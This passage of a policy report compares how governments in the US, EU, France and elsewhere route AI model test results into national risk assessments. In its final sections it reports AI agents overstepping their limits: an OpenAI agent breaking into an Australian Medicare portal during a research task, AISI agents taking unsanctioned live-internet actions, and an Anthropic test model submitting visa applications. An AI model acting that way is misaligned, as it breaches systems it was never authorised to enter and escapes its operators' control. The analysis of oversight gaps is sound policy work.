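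| NSA | Helps set the classified cyber threshold; its director applies it | Sought access to all models in August; participants not public |
| Treasury and CISA | Help develop the classified benchmarks | Framework finished in August; unpublished on 10 September |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted on the benchmarks | Reported to have a growing role in managing CAISI |

### The catastrophic risk law of 2022

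Congress separately required an assessment of catastrophic risks before any of these testing arrangements existed. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the worst dangers over the next 30 years. They had one year to produce the first report and must update it every ten years.

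The law covers pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, severe changes in climate, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies, a category that includes loss of control of AI. It also deals with much larger disasters than the UK's NSRA does. The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one serious enough to significantly harm civilisation worldwide, whereas an event that kills just over 1,000 people in the UK can get the NSRA's top impact score for deaths.

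Homeland Security assigned the assessment to a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for it. RAND published it in October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline. The assessment covered AI as one of six hazards and concluded that AI could worsen several of the others, such as nuclear war and pandemics. It also found great uncertainty about AI's own risks.

Government tests can have contributed very little to RAND's assessment, because the institute at NIST had signed its first agreements only two months earlier and published its joint evaluation of Anthropic's model the month after. Homeland Security could update the assessment early, but the next one is not due until 2033. By then, the models that CAISI tested in 2026 will probably be long out of date.

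The law also told Homeland Security to add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal response plans and to test it in an exercise. This requirement is the part of the law most like the UK's system, in which planners use scenarios to check whether the country could cope. An exercise with an AI scenario would show which agency tried to take charge and whether it had the necessary powers. The organisers could base the scenario on CAISI's results without first agreeing on how likely it is.

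### The annual threat assessment

The Director of National Intelligence gives Congress an annual assessment of worldwide threats and normally publishes an unclassified version. It is closer to the judgments of the UK's intelligence agencies than to the NSRA. Analysts describe what states and groups are likely to do, but they do not score the impact of every danger or assign each one to a department that must prepare for it.

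The 2025 edition dealt first with criminals and terrorists and then with major states such as China and Russia. One of its main judgments about AI was that China wants to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. An assessment organised by adversary can easily cover China's ambitions or a terrorist who uses AI to plan an attack, but has no obvious place for an American company's model that escapes its operators.

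Test results could reach intelligence analysts fairly easily. CAISI is required to work with the intelligence community on evaluations, and its tests of Chinese models are relevant to how quickly China is catching up. The NSA is part of the intelligence community, so analysts elsewhere could presumably ask for its results too. None of this shows that a particular test changed a published judgment, and if one did, the published version would probably include only the conclusion.

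### The national risk register ordered in 2025

On 18 March 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state and local preparedness that called for a national risk register, the closest American counterpart to the UK's National Risk Register. The order gave the national security adviser 240 days, until mid-November 2025, to coordinate the work. The register was to identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, and its figures were to guide federal budgets, intelligence work, and investment by states and private companies.

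AI tests could be useful for such a register. If the NSA found that models had become much better at attacking industrial equipment, officials could raise their estimate of the likelihood of an attack on the electricity grid and compare it with the likelihood of a severe storm. They would still need other evidence about attackers and defences.

The phrase "natural and malign" would not clearly cover loss of control. An AI agent that disabled a power grid while pursuing a harmless goal would be neither a natural hazard nor, in the usual sense, a malign one. Officials could interpret the phrase broadly, but Congress's 2022 wording covers accidents explicitly.

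It is unclear what happened to the register. The order did not tell officials to use CAISI's findings or set up a public process like the UK's. But private companies could base investments on the figures only if the government shared at least some of them.

| Assessment | Responsible body | Could AI tests contribute? | Evidence that they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk assessment, 2024 | Homeland Security and FEMA; RAND did the research | Yes, in the next edition | Little was available in time |
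| Annual threat assessment | Director of National Intelligence | Yes, through the NSA or CAISI's work with analysts | None public |
| National risk register, ordered in 2025 | National security adviser | Yes, for attacks on infrastructure | None public |

Agencies have also written separate assessments of AI risks in sectors such as energy and water, and federal auditors have criticised these assessments. The United States has no rule that connects all this work, whereas in the UK, risk owners must at least consider how AI affects their risks.

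### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body that could connect testing with assessment. It coordinates federal policy on AI and reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is also responsible for the annual threat assessment as Director of National Intelligence. Clayton was a Wall Street lawyer and a financial regulator, and has no background in technology, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

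The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, Homeland Security or FEMA. The civilian testing centre and the departments with a legal duty to assess catastrophic risks therefore have no representative among the leaders, although the Force can ask them for evidence.

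Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that the Force had 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and the federal government's role. The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with Trump's announcement. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) instead counts from 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, which would make the report due on about 12 February. TechRadar reported that the charter allows for an extension or for the work to pass to another body.

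Under the charter, the Force will review AI risks and how companies report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. It will then recommend how to improve the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting. They may still recommend some, but they are more likely to suggest better coordination because the Force was told to work within existing powers.

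The members also agreed to commission a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last subject is the clearest sign that anyone in the administration plans to assess loss of control. Sacks, who had warned about excessive testing, is on the council. He may press its other members to justify any new tests they propose, but he could also make it harder for them to recommend tests that would slow companies down.

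Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, attempts to bypass safeguards and other problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but without a new rule it is unclear what they would do to a company that reported late.

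The reporting system could be more useful for assessing risk than the report due in February. Officials in both countries have model tests, but they have no reliable count of how often AI systems act outside their limits or help someone commit a crime. Even an incomplete count would show whether such events were becoming more common, if companies used the same definition every month.

The Justice Department could add evidence from criminal cases. On 13 October it created its own task force, which will coordinate cases of AI misuse and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The task force can ask prosecutors to tell it when they open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. That would give it an unusually broad view of how criminals use AI, but mostly after the harm has occurred.

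The Force's purpose may affect how it uses this evidence. Trump created it to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind could expose the country to dangers from its adversaries. That risk is reasonable to assess, but if the same officials must also assess the danger of moving too fast, they may demand stronger evidence for the latter because it would require them to slow down. The UK's AI Taskforce, which promotes growth, has a similar conflict, but it does not also run the national risk assessment.

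### The case for security agencies

The NSA knows things that CAISI cannot easily learn. It tracks foreign hackers, so its staff can judge whether a technique that a model used in a test is new or one that a hostile state has had for years. They may also know about undisclosed flaws in widely used software. If a model found one of these flaws by itself, the NSA would recognise a serious threat that a civilian tester might mistake for a minor discovery.

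Secret benchmarks also have technical advantages. They prevent developers from training a model on the test questions, which would make its score misleadingly high or low. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a critic of the order, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

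Security agencies are also closer to the people who can respond. Trump made the NSA work with CISA, which helps infrastructure operators defend themselves, so a worrying test result could lead to a warning or a software fix before a model's release. Some people similarly told the Associated Press that moving CAISI closer to the White House could bring it prominence and perhaps money, which it badly needs.

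### The case for a civilian tester

Hickok mainly objects that almost nobody can check the NSA's decisions. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or give federal auditors a role, and people cannot use freedom of information requests to obtain the criteria or the results. Smaller developers may not know what the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. By contrast, regulators who approve drugs or test cars publish at least some of their criteria and records.

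Liu's narrower criticism is that an error in the tests could go unnoticed because the NSA's director has authority over both setting the standard and judging which models meet it. If the benchmark left out an important type of attack, every model would look safer than it was, and the people best placed to notice the omission would be those who had designed the benchmark.

Trust is another difficulty. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which has been in a public dispute with Anthropic, and its job includes breaking into foreign networks. Anthropic might reasonably worry about giving it an unreleased model with the safeguards removed. An American company that shared everything could also find it harder to sell to foreign customers. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would accept the NSA's word that a model is safe. They could examine a published evaluation for themselves.

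The NSA's threshold also covers only cyber capabilities. A new model that is mediocre at hacking but gives accurate, step-by-step help with making a nerve agent would not become a covered frontier model, and its developer would not be asked under the order to give the government 30 days' access. CAISI could discover the problem under its own agreement and tell the developer. If CAISI missed it, nothing else in the order would require anyone to look for it.

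The gap is probably larger for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, who researches how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely they behave in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made in the process. Checking every step takes time and specialists, and a centre with $10 million a year is short of both.

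But a civilian tester is not necessarily independent. White House officials were apparently able to stop most of CAISI's public assessments and remove its director without changing any law. Like the NSA, CAISI also relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. To make CAISI independent, Congress would have to protect its budget, director and right to publish, whichever part of government it belongs to.

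The argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, the software flaws and the intelligence about attackers, and much weaker for the conclusions. AISI reported how often Mythos finished a simulated network attack but did not publish instructions that a criminal could follow. In the United States, the NSA could run secret cyber tests, and CAISI could publish a summary and lead on other dangers.

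Liu proposes a more modest change, in which federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would check the standards and security agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and specialists, and their contracts limit work for outside clients, so they would not depend on AI companies for money. RAND's assessment came from a centre of the same type, which shows that the government is used to asking them for sensitive advice. NIST would also publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, which would help a water company, for example, find out whether it could get a model early. However, the public would still not know which models the NSA had found dangerous.

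## AI institutes and risk assessment in the EU and other countries

The European Commission can make a developer hand over a model, which neither AISI nor CAISI can do. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, has had the power to demand documents, examine a model and seek fines against a developer that refuses. These powers could do much to fill gaps in the information companies provide, but no published EU document appears to describe how the AI Office's information would reach the officials who assess risks to the EU as a whole. France, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and Australia each have an AI institute, but they have no documented route from it to their national risk assessors either.

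### What developers owe the AI Office

The AI Act has special rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that comes from a model's most powerful capabilities, can spread widely, and could significantly affect the EU's market, public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model is powerful enough to fall under these rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that most frontier models exceed.

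Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 gives the details. Developers who sign it agree to examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They send the AI Office a report on each model before they put it on the EU market. They have two days to make a first report if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, such as the theft of the model, and ten days for a death.

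The EU's rules explicitly cover loss of control, whereas in the UK the only place it is known to appear is the unpublished AI Risk Register. The code also calls for developers to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, which AISI's testers do not do.

Each developer makes this estimate for its own model, but a government needs to know the chance of a disaster from any model. Suppose ten developers each put the chance of a catastrophic cyber attack at 2%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 18%. On the UK's scale, the likelihood score would rise from 3 for each model to 4 for the country. Someone has to combine the estimates to find the overall risk, and only the AI Office receives all of them.

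The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists what the Commission can do if a developer breaks the rules on systemic risk. It can ask for information or access to the model, require the developer to reduce the risk, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

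These powers are geographically limited because a developer must report to the EU only on models it puts on the EU market. It could probably avoid this duty by keeping a model out of Europe. Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, and the AI Office may have had no more right to see it than AISI did. In July, the Commission complained that companies and foreign governments often decide who can use such models without explaining their criteria. It promised guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers could give European organisations access, but the guidance will not be binding.

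The AI Office also needs people who can test what it receives. In the action plan, the European Commission acknowledged that most leading external evaluators are based elsewhere in the world. It plans to support an EU evaluation centre from 2027, which must cover cyber security and could also cover biology. The centre would give "early warning signals" when it found a risk. The Commission did not say which officials would receive these signals or how they would have to respond.

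### The scientific panel

In June 2026, the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, including how to classify and test them. It can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a "qualified alert" in the European Commission's *Article 90*, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk and should come under the stricter rules.

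The European Commission's regulation on the panel requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which is a fairly high bar. With 60 members, that means at least 31 people. The requirement protects developers from a warning based on one expert's hunch, but it could also delay a well-founded one. If 20 specialists in biology were alarmed and the other members felt unqualified to judge, the panel could not issue an alert, though the specialists could still tell the AI Office informally.

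After an alert from the panel, the Commission may use its powers to investigate, once it has informed the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative. The Commission can also decide to do nothing. Even so, the panel's alert can start an inquiry, whereas the experts who review the UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) can only challenge what a department has written.

The alert still goes to a regulator, whose job is to make the model safer or get it off the market. An emergency planner would use the same warning to work out what would happen to hospitals and power companies if the regulator acted too late, but the alert procedure doesn't require anyone to ask planners for that assessment.

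### Whether any of this reaches the EU-wide assessment

The EU acknowledged in March 2025 that it had no integrated assessment of the risks and threats it faces. In the *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission and the High Representative, who leads the EU's foreign policy, promised to write one with the help of EU agencies, covering every sector and every kind of hazard. The evidence they listed included scientific analysis, early-warning systems, satellite data, existing EU and national assessments, and information from businesses. Member states would send intelligence through the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity, the EU's joint civilian and military analysis service. They did not list the AI Office, its incident reports or tests of AI models.

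The Commission planned to finish the assessment in 2026. A timeline in Lentini's *An analysis of current and emerging risks* seems to put completion in December. Lentini works at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The assessment does not appear to have been published by early December. The public may never see all of it, because the strategy says only that it will be presented to the European Parliament and the Council "when relevant".

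The EU's next overview of risks will probably mention AI, since the Joint Research Centre had already planned to update the overview with "new threats like AI". The European Commission's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* (2025) announced the centre's July 2025 analysis of 47 natural and human-made risks. It is less clear whether the next overview will use what the AI Office knows about particular models, because it could describe AI as a general trend without evidence from the office.

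They could get that evidence in several ways:

- The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its staff could simply brief the colleagues who are writing the assessment.
- ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, publishes an annual survey of threats, and the strategy asks EU agencies to contribute.
- Member states could learn something through the AI Board, include it in their national risk assessments and send those to Brussels.
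- The Joint Research Centre studies disaster risk and is also helping to build a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security.

All four routes are inferred, and each has a weakness. For example, the Joint Research Centre's platform will test how well AI helps defenders find and fix flaws, which the European Commission says is different from evaluating a model's systemic risks. The centre could therefore run many tests and learn little about whether a model might escape its developer's control.

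Confidentiality is another obstacle. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other sensitive information they receive from developers, so AI Office staff may hesitate to share a developer's report with people writing a document for 27 governments. They could write a summary that names no company, as AISI did in its Trends Report, but someone would have to request it.

Evidence from AI tests might fit into the EU's existing disaster scenarios. The European Commission's *Advancing risk management and resilience-building in Europe* (2025) names ten, including a severe pandemic, a terrorist attack, an energy crisis and extreme winter weather combined with a cyber problem. Officials use the scenarios to decide, among other things, what emergency equipment and teams the EU needs, but keep the contents secret. A finding about AI and pathogens could change the pandemic scenario,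 and one about AI and hacking could change the winter scenario. Loss of control over AI has no obvious place in the ten, although the Commission can add scenarios as risks change.

Assessing risk across the EU also means combining evidence that was not designed to be combined. Lentini reported that her colleagues had reviewed 38 reports by EU institutions from the previous five years and found different methods, different definitions and data kept in separate places. They recommended making the reports compatible without requiring a single method. The AI Office's concept of systemic risk would add another definition to reconcile, since it includes, for instance, harm to fundamental rights, which a civil protection official would not normally treat as an emergency.

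The EU has a separate threat assessment for security and defence, which it updated in 2026. According to CSDS (2026), a research centre at a Brussels university, the assessment emphasises defence production and deterring Russia. Evidence about hostile states' use of AI might belong there, but it does not replace the all-hazards assessment that the Commission promised.

If an AI agent disrupted the computers at a large European port, the developer would tell the AI Office within two days, provided it had signed the code. The port would contact its own country's authorities, who might ask the EU's emergency centre for help. Two parts of the European Commission could then have separate accounts of the same event. The Commission planned a "crisis dashboard" to bring together the alert systems of different sectors, which would be a natural place to combine the two accounts, but no public document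 appears to include the AI Office's incident reports among those systems.

### France and its shared secretariat

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) in January 2025. The institute is a partnership between existing organisations and has no legal identity of its own. Its members are ANSSI, the national cyber security agency; Inria, a computer science research institute; LNE, the national measurement laboratory; and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms.

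Two offices steer INESIA: the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise and the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister. The SGDSN prepares meetings of the national defence and security council, coordinates the government's plans for major crises and oversees ANSSI, so the office that helps set priorities for AI testing also prepares the country for emergencies. AISI had no comparable position until it moved to the centre of government in July 2026.

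No public French assessment of national risks appears to use a result from INESIA, even though the institute and the national risk assessment share leadership. The SGDSN published a National Strategic Review in July 2025, when INESIA was less than six months old and could have contributed little. The SGDSN may have used later INESIA results in classified work.

The arrangement might not be enough. Senior officials can steer INESIA by agreeing on its programme without ever introducing its testers to the people who write crisis plans. Responsibility for emergencies is also divided, because the interior ministry runs civil protection. The economy ministry has an interest in helping French companies sell AI, so the two offices that steer INESIA may want different things from the same test.

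Cyber findings would reach threat analysts most directly. ANSSI's specialists belong to INESIA, and their colleagues track attacks on French networks, so a worrying result could reach those analysts without leaving ANSSI. A finding about a model that deceives its operators would more likely come from Inria or another research team, which has no equivalent analysts to tell. Similarly, the UK's AISI has a natural partner for cyber attacks but not for loss of control.

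When time and money are short, INESIA advises other testers to start by identifying which decision a test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). If the SGDSN followed this advice, it could name the crisis planners as users of particular tests and tell INESIA what result would make them revise a plan. That would document a link between the tests and crisis planning, even if the results stayed secret.

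France also depends on the European Commission for information it cannot demand itself, because the Commission holds the power to investigate general-purpose models. Developers report incidents to national authorities only "as appropriate", and the AI Office must tell the AI Board about the measures it takes but does not have to share every report. A French planner may therefore learn more about an unreleased American model from INESIA's voluntary contacts than through the AI Act.

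### Five other countries

The table shows the arrangements in five more countries, with the date of the latest evidence for each. "Not found" means no public evidence was available, so a private arrangement may still exist.

| Country | AI testing body and host | Testing role | Legal powers over frontier developers | National risk body | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in an agency of the economy ministry (2024) | Co-led a joint test in several languages (2025) | Government can investigate and give advice, without fines (2025 law) | National Resilience Promotion Headquarters, mainly for natural disasters (2013 law) | Not found |
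| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a research institute under the science ministry (2024) | Took part in the same test (2025) | Developers of the largest models must assess risks and report to the science ministry (January 2026) | Ministry of the Interior and Safety (2024) | Not found |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, in the innovation ministry (2024) | Took part in the same test (2025) | Not found; a proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 | Public Safety Canada (2023) | Not found |
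| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, in a university, with support from the government's digital regulator (2024) | Co-led the same test (2025) | Not found | National Security Coordination Secretariat, in the Prime Minister's Office (2024) | Not found |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department (announced November 2025) | Government researchers contributed to the same test (2025) | Not found; the national AI plan relied on existing laws (December 2025) | National Emergency Management Agency (2022) | Not found |

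All five governments connected their institutes to ministries or agencies for science, industry or digital technology, and made other bodies responsible for national emergencies. This makes sense if the institute's main purpose is to help companies build AI that customers trust. But when a test reveals a danger, the institute has to report it to another part of government, whose officials may have no experience with AI tests.

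South Korea has the strongest legal starting point of the five. Under its AI Basic Act, developers whose models exceed a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. No public rule appears to require the science ministry to pass a summary of those results to the interior ministry, which prepares the country for disasters. Such a rule would connect the two systems without giving companies any new duties.

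In Japan and Canada, the risk assessment itself may be the larger obstacle. Japan's process grew out of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and Canada's first public National Risk Profile, in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods. If a test shows that a model can break into a power company, a document about natural hazards has no entry to update. These governments might cover AI in intelligence or cyber assessments instead, but then nobody compares AI risk with flood risk when deciding how to spend money on preparation.

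Singapore's institute is at Nanyang Technological University, which may help it recruit researchers and work openly with other countries. This also puts its testers further from the security officials in the Prime Minister's Office. In a small government, however, the two groups may well talk informally by telephone, which would leave no public record.

In Australia, 64 experts scored AI threats using the UK's method, and the other four countries could use this exercise as a model. Because it was not an official assessment, no department had to accept its scores or prepare for the threats. Australia's new institute could supply evidence for an official version, but the emergency agency or another part of government would have to agree to run it.

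### What the international network shares

AI institutes have compared their testing methods since November 2024 through a network originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI and CAISI had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names.

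In its first joint exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested one model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and compared the results. The members wanted to know how much the results differed because of the way each institute ran the test, so they focused on lessons about method and gave little attention to the model's behaviour. A later exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), and researchers from Australia's national science agency contributed.

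This work is useful for assessing risk. If France and Canada get different results from the same model, their ministers need to know whether one institute gave the model more time, asked clearer questions or graded the answers more leniently. Otherwise, the two governments could reach different conclusions about a threat because their tests used different software settings.

The network met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, which is meant for independent testers. The guidance covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get a model's best performance, and keep records that help find mistakes. The members planned to work next on AI agents, which are harder to test because they take many steps and can change the systems they use.

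Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes are not entitled to see one another's secrets. In its mission statement, the network said that members might share the results of their domestic tests "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whoever has the results. According to AISI, the Canadian institute argues for openness about a test's purpose and method but would withhold details about weapons, hacking data and ways round a model's safeguards.

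AI institutes can use the same tests without having access to each other's classified findings. To share a classified finding, the government that owns it has to agree to release it, and the recipient needs staff with security clearance and a secure place to keep it. If the finding concerns an unreleased model, the developer may also have to consent. Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States already exchange intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes New Zealand. However, the alliance does not cover the network's other six members, and because it is an arrangement between intelligence agencies, an AI institute does not automatically receive what its own country's agencies know.

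Even close allies can lose access. The UK was coordinating the network in September 2026 when AISI could not test Mythos 5.1.

Shared methods are most useful for models that anyone can download, because a member can repeat another institute's test and give its own risk assessors the result. For a closed model, a government without access has to wait for the model's release or use what others publish. In July 2026, the European Commission cited AISI's public research as evidence that AI's hacking abilities were growing quickly.

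## Risks and decisions without a clear owner

A government can mishandle an AI risk in four ways even when all its officials work conscientiously. The risk may have no owner. Several bodies may each own part of it, so that none considers the whole. The owner may lack the powers or information to act. Or someone may report a danger to people who have no duty to respond.

In 2023, ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, found that year that no regulator had clear overall oversight of AI in recruitment, education, policing or central government departments, according to Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. Few of the harms in those areas would be catastrophic. There is less public evidence about who is responsible for the risk of losing control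 of AI. Jarvis told Parliament that the AI Risk Register included loss-of-control scenarios, but ministers have not named the departments that own them. Officials may have chosen an owner privately, but an AI company that needed to warn that owner urgently would not know whom to call.

UK regulators are often responsible for AI risks they lack the power to control. They cannot test an AI system before its release, or block the release if they consider the risks unacceptable, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in Wired-Gov's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test unreleased models, but only if developers agree. No one is required to respond to its findings, so a department can read an AISI report and leave its risk score unchanged without explaining why.

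### The US audit of sector assessments

The most systematic evidence on divided ownership comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and banking, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days. In December 2024 GAO compared all 17 assessments, which covered 16 sectors and one subsector, with six steps it considered the foundation of a sound risk assessment.

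No agency fully completed all six steps. Every agency listed how its sector used AI, but most did not fully identify the risks or how likely they were. None measured the level of risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the harm it would do, so they could not properly match remedies to risks. The Department of Homeland Security, which collected the assessments, therefore could not have used them to tell whether AI posed a greater danger to the water supply or to the banks.

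There were other causes besides divided ownership. The agencies complained about the 90-day deadline, and GAO found that Homeland Security's guidance had left out some of the steps. Homeland Security issued a better template in August 2024, but it still had gaps. GAO recommended that the department fill them quickly, and the department agreed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which had also required the agencies to repeat their assessments every year. It is unclear whether they have repeated them.

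Even with better guidance, each agency would still look at only one sector. If copies of the same AI agent disrupted a bank and a power company on the same day, two agencies would each see an ordinary failure, and someone else would have to notice the connection.

### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the response. The timeline below mostly follows Information Age's account of those documents, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Services Australia runs Medicare, and the Australian Signals Directorate is the country's counterpart to GCHQ.

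| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
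| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, rates the impact "low", tells the Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 17 September | Gallagher's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the Australian AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review | 97 |

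OpenAI said in its email that it had no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct implications minor. But OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

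The news took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for the next 29 it knew but did not tell Australia. The government's delay was only the last nine days, so faster communication between Australian officials would have helped much less than earlier detection or an earlier email from OpenAI.

### Who should have detected, reported, assessed and led

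Services Australia ran the portal and OpenAI ran the agent, so both had a chance to detect the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" in 2024. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations from the ANAO. The audit covered incident management and does not show that a better-run agency would have noticed this breach.

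OpenAI was better placed to detect the breach, since it knew which agents it was running and what it had asked them to do. But it found the breach only by reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company now monitors models in real time during training, and that this had let it warn New South Wales of another incident within 48 hours. Much faster detection was evidently possible, though the company may not have had the tools for it in June.

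Only OpenAI could have reported the breach in August. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical people. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It is less clear whether the company broke any law by waiting. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had committed no offence. The federal police said they had neither received a formal report of a crime nor begun an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

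Services Australia assessed the breach as a weakness in its own software. On that basis, a "low" rating was reasonable, because the agent had apparently taken no personal information. But nobody had yet assessed the more worrying fact that an AI agent had broken into a government computer to complete an ordinary research task. The Australian AI Safety Institute was the obvious body to do this, but Services Australia had not contacted it when an adviser in Gallagher's office asked on 19 September. The adviser suggested contacting the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

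The agency's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, said his staff had focused on confirming the problem, fixing it and looking for other intrusions. A cyber team should do that first. But the institute could have used the same week to ask OpenAI what else the agent had done and whether the company was still running it.

Services Australia led the response for the first few days because it owned the portal. The Signals Directorate joined on day five after the email, and the coordinator whose title suggests that she should lead on national cyber incidents was told four days later. Ministers then set up a taskforce, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took charge of the review. The department's *Terms of Reference* asked for recommendations on reporting duties, the roles of different bodies and how officials should escalate incidents, presumably because the existing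 arrangements were unclear.

The portal and the software flaw both had an owner throughout, but no one in the Australian government was responsible for dealing with the agent's behaviour until at least the ninth day. This was because officials had procedures for a cyber attack and the incident looked like a small one.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings behind them. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although some headlines, such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), made the result sound settled. Albanese went further than the review, promising a regulator that could impose large penalties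 and saying the government would consider making companies report incidents rapidly and allow independent tests of their models. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, so until then Australia will still depend mostly on companies' goodwill.

### Who oversees the tester

AISI had a similar problem with its own agents. In July 2026, they took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test. AISI published its account a week after noticing the actions, whereas OpenAI took 29 days after recording the Australian breach to tell anyone in Australia. But in both cases, the organisation responsible for the agents also investigated their actions and decided what to disclose.

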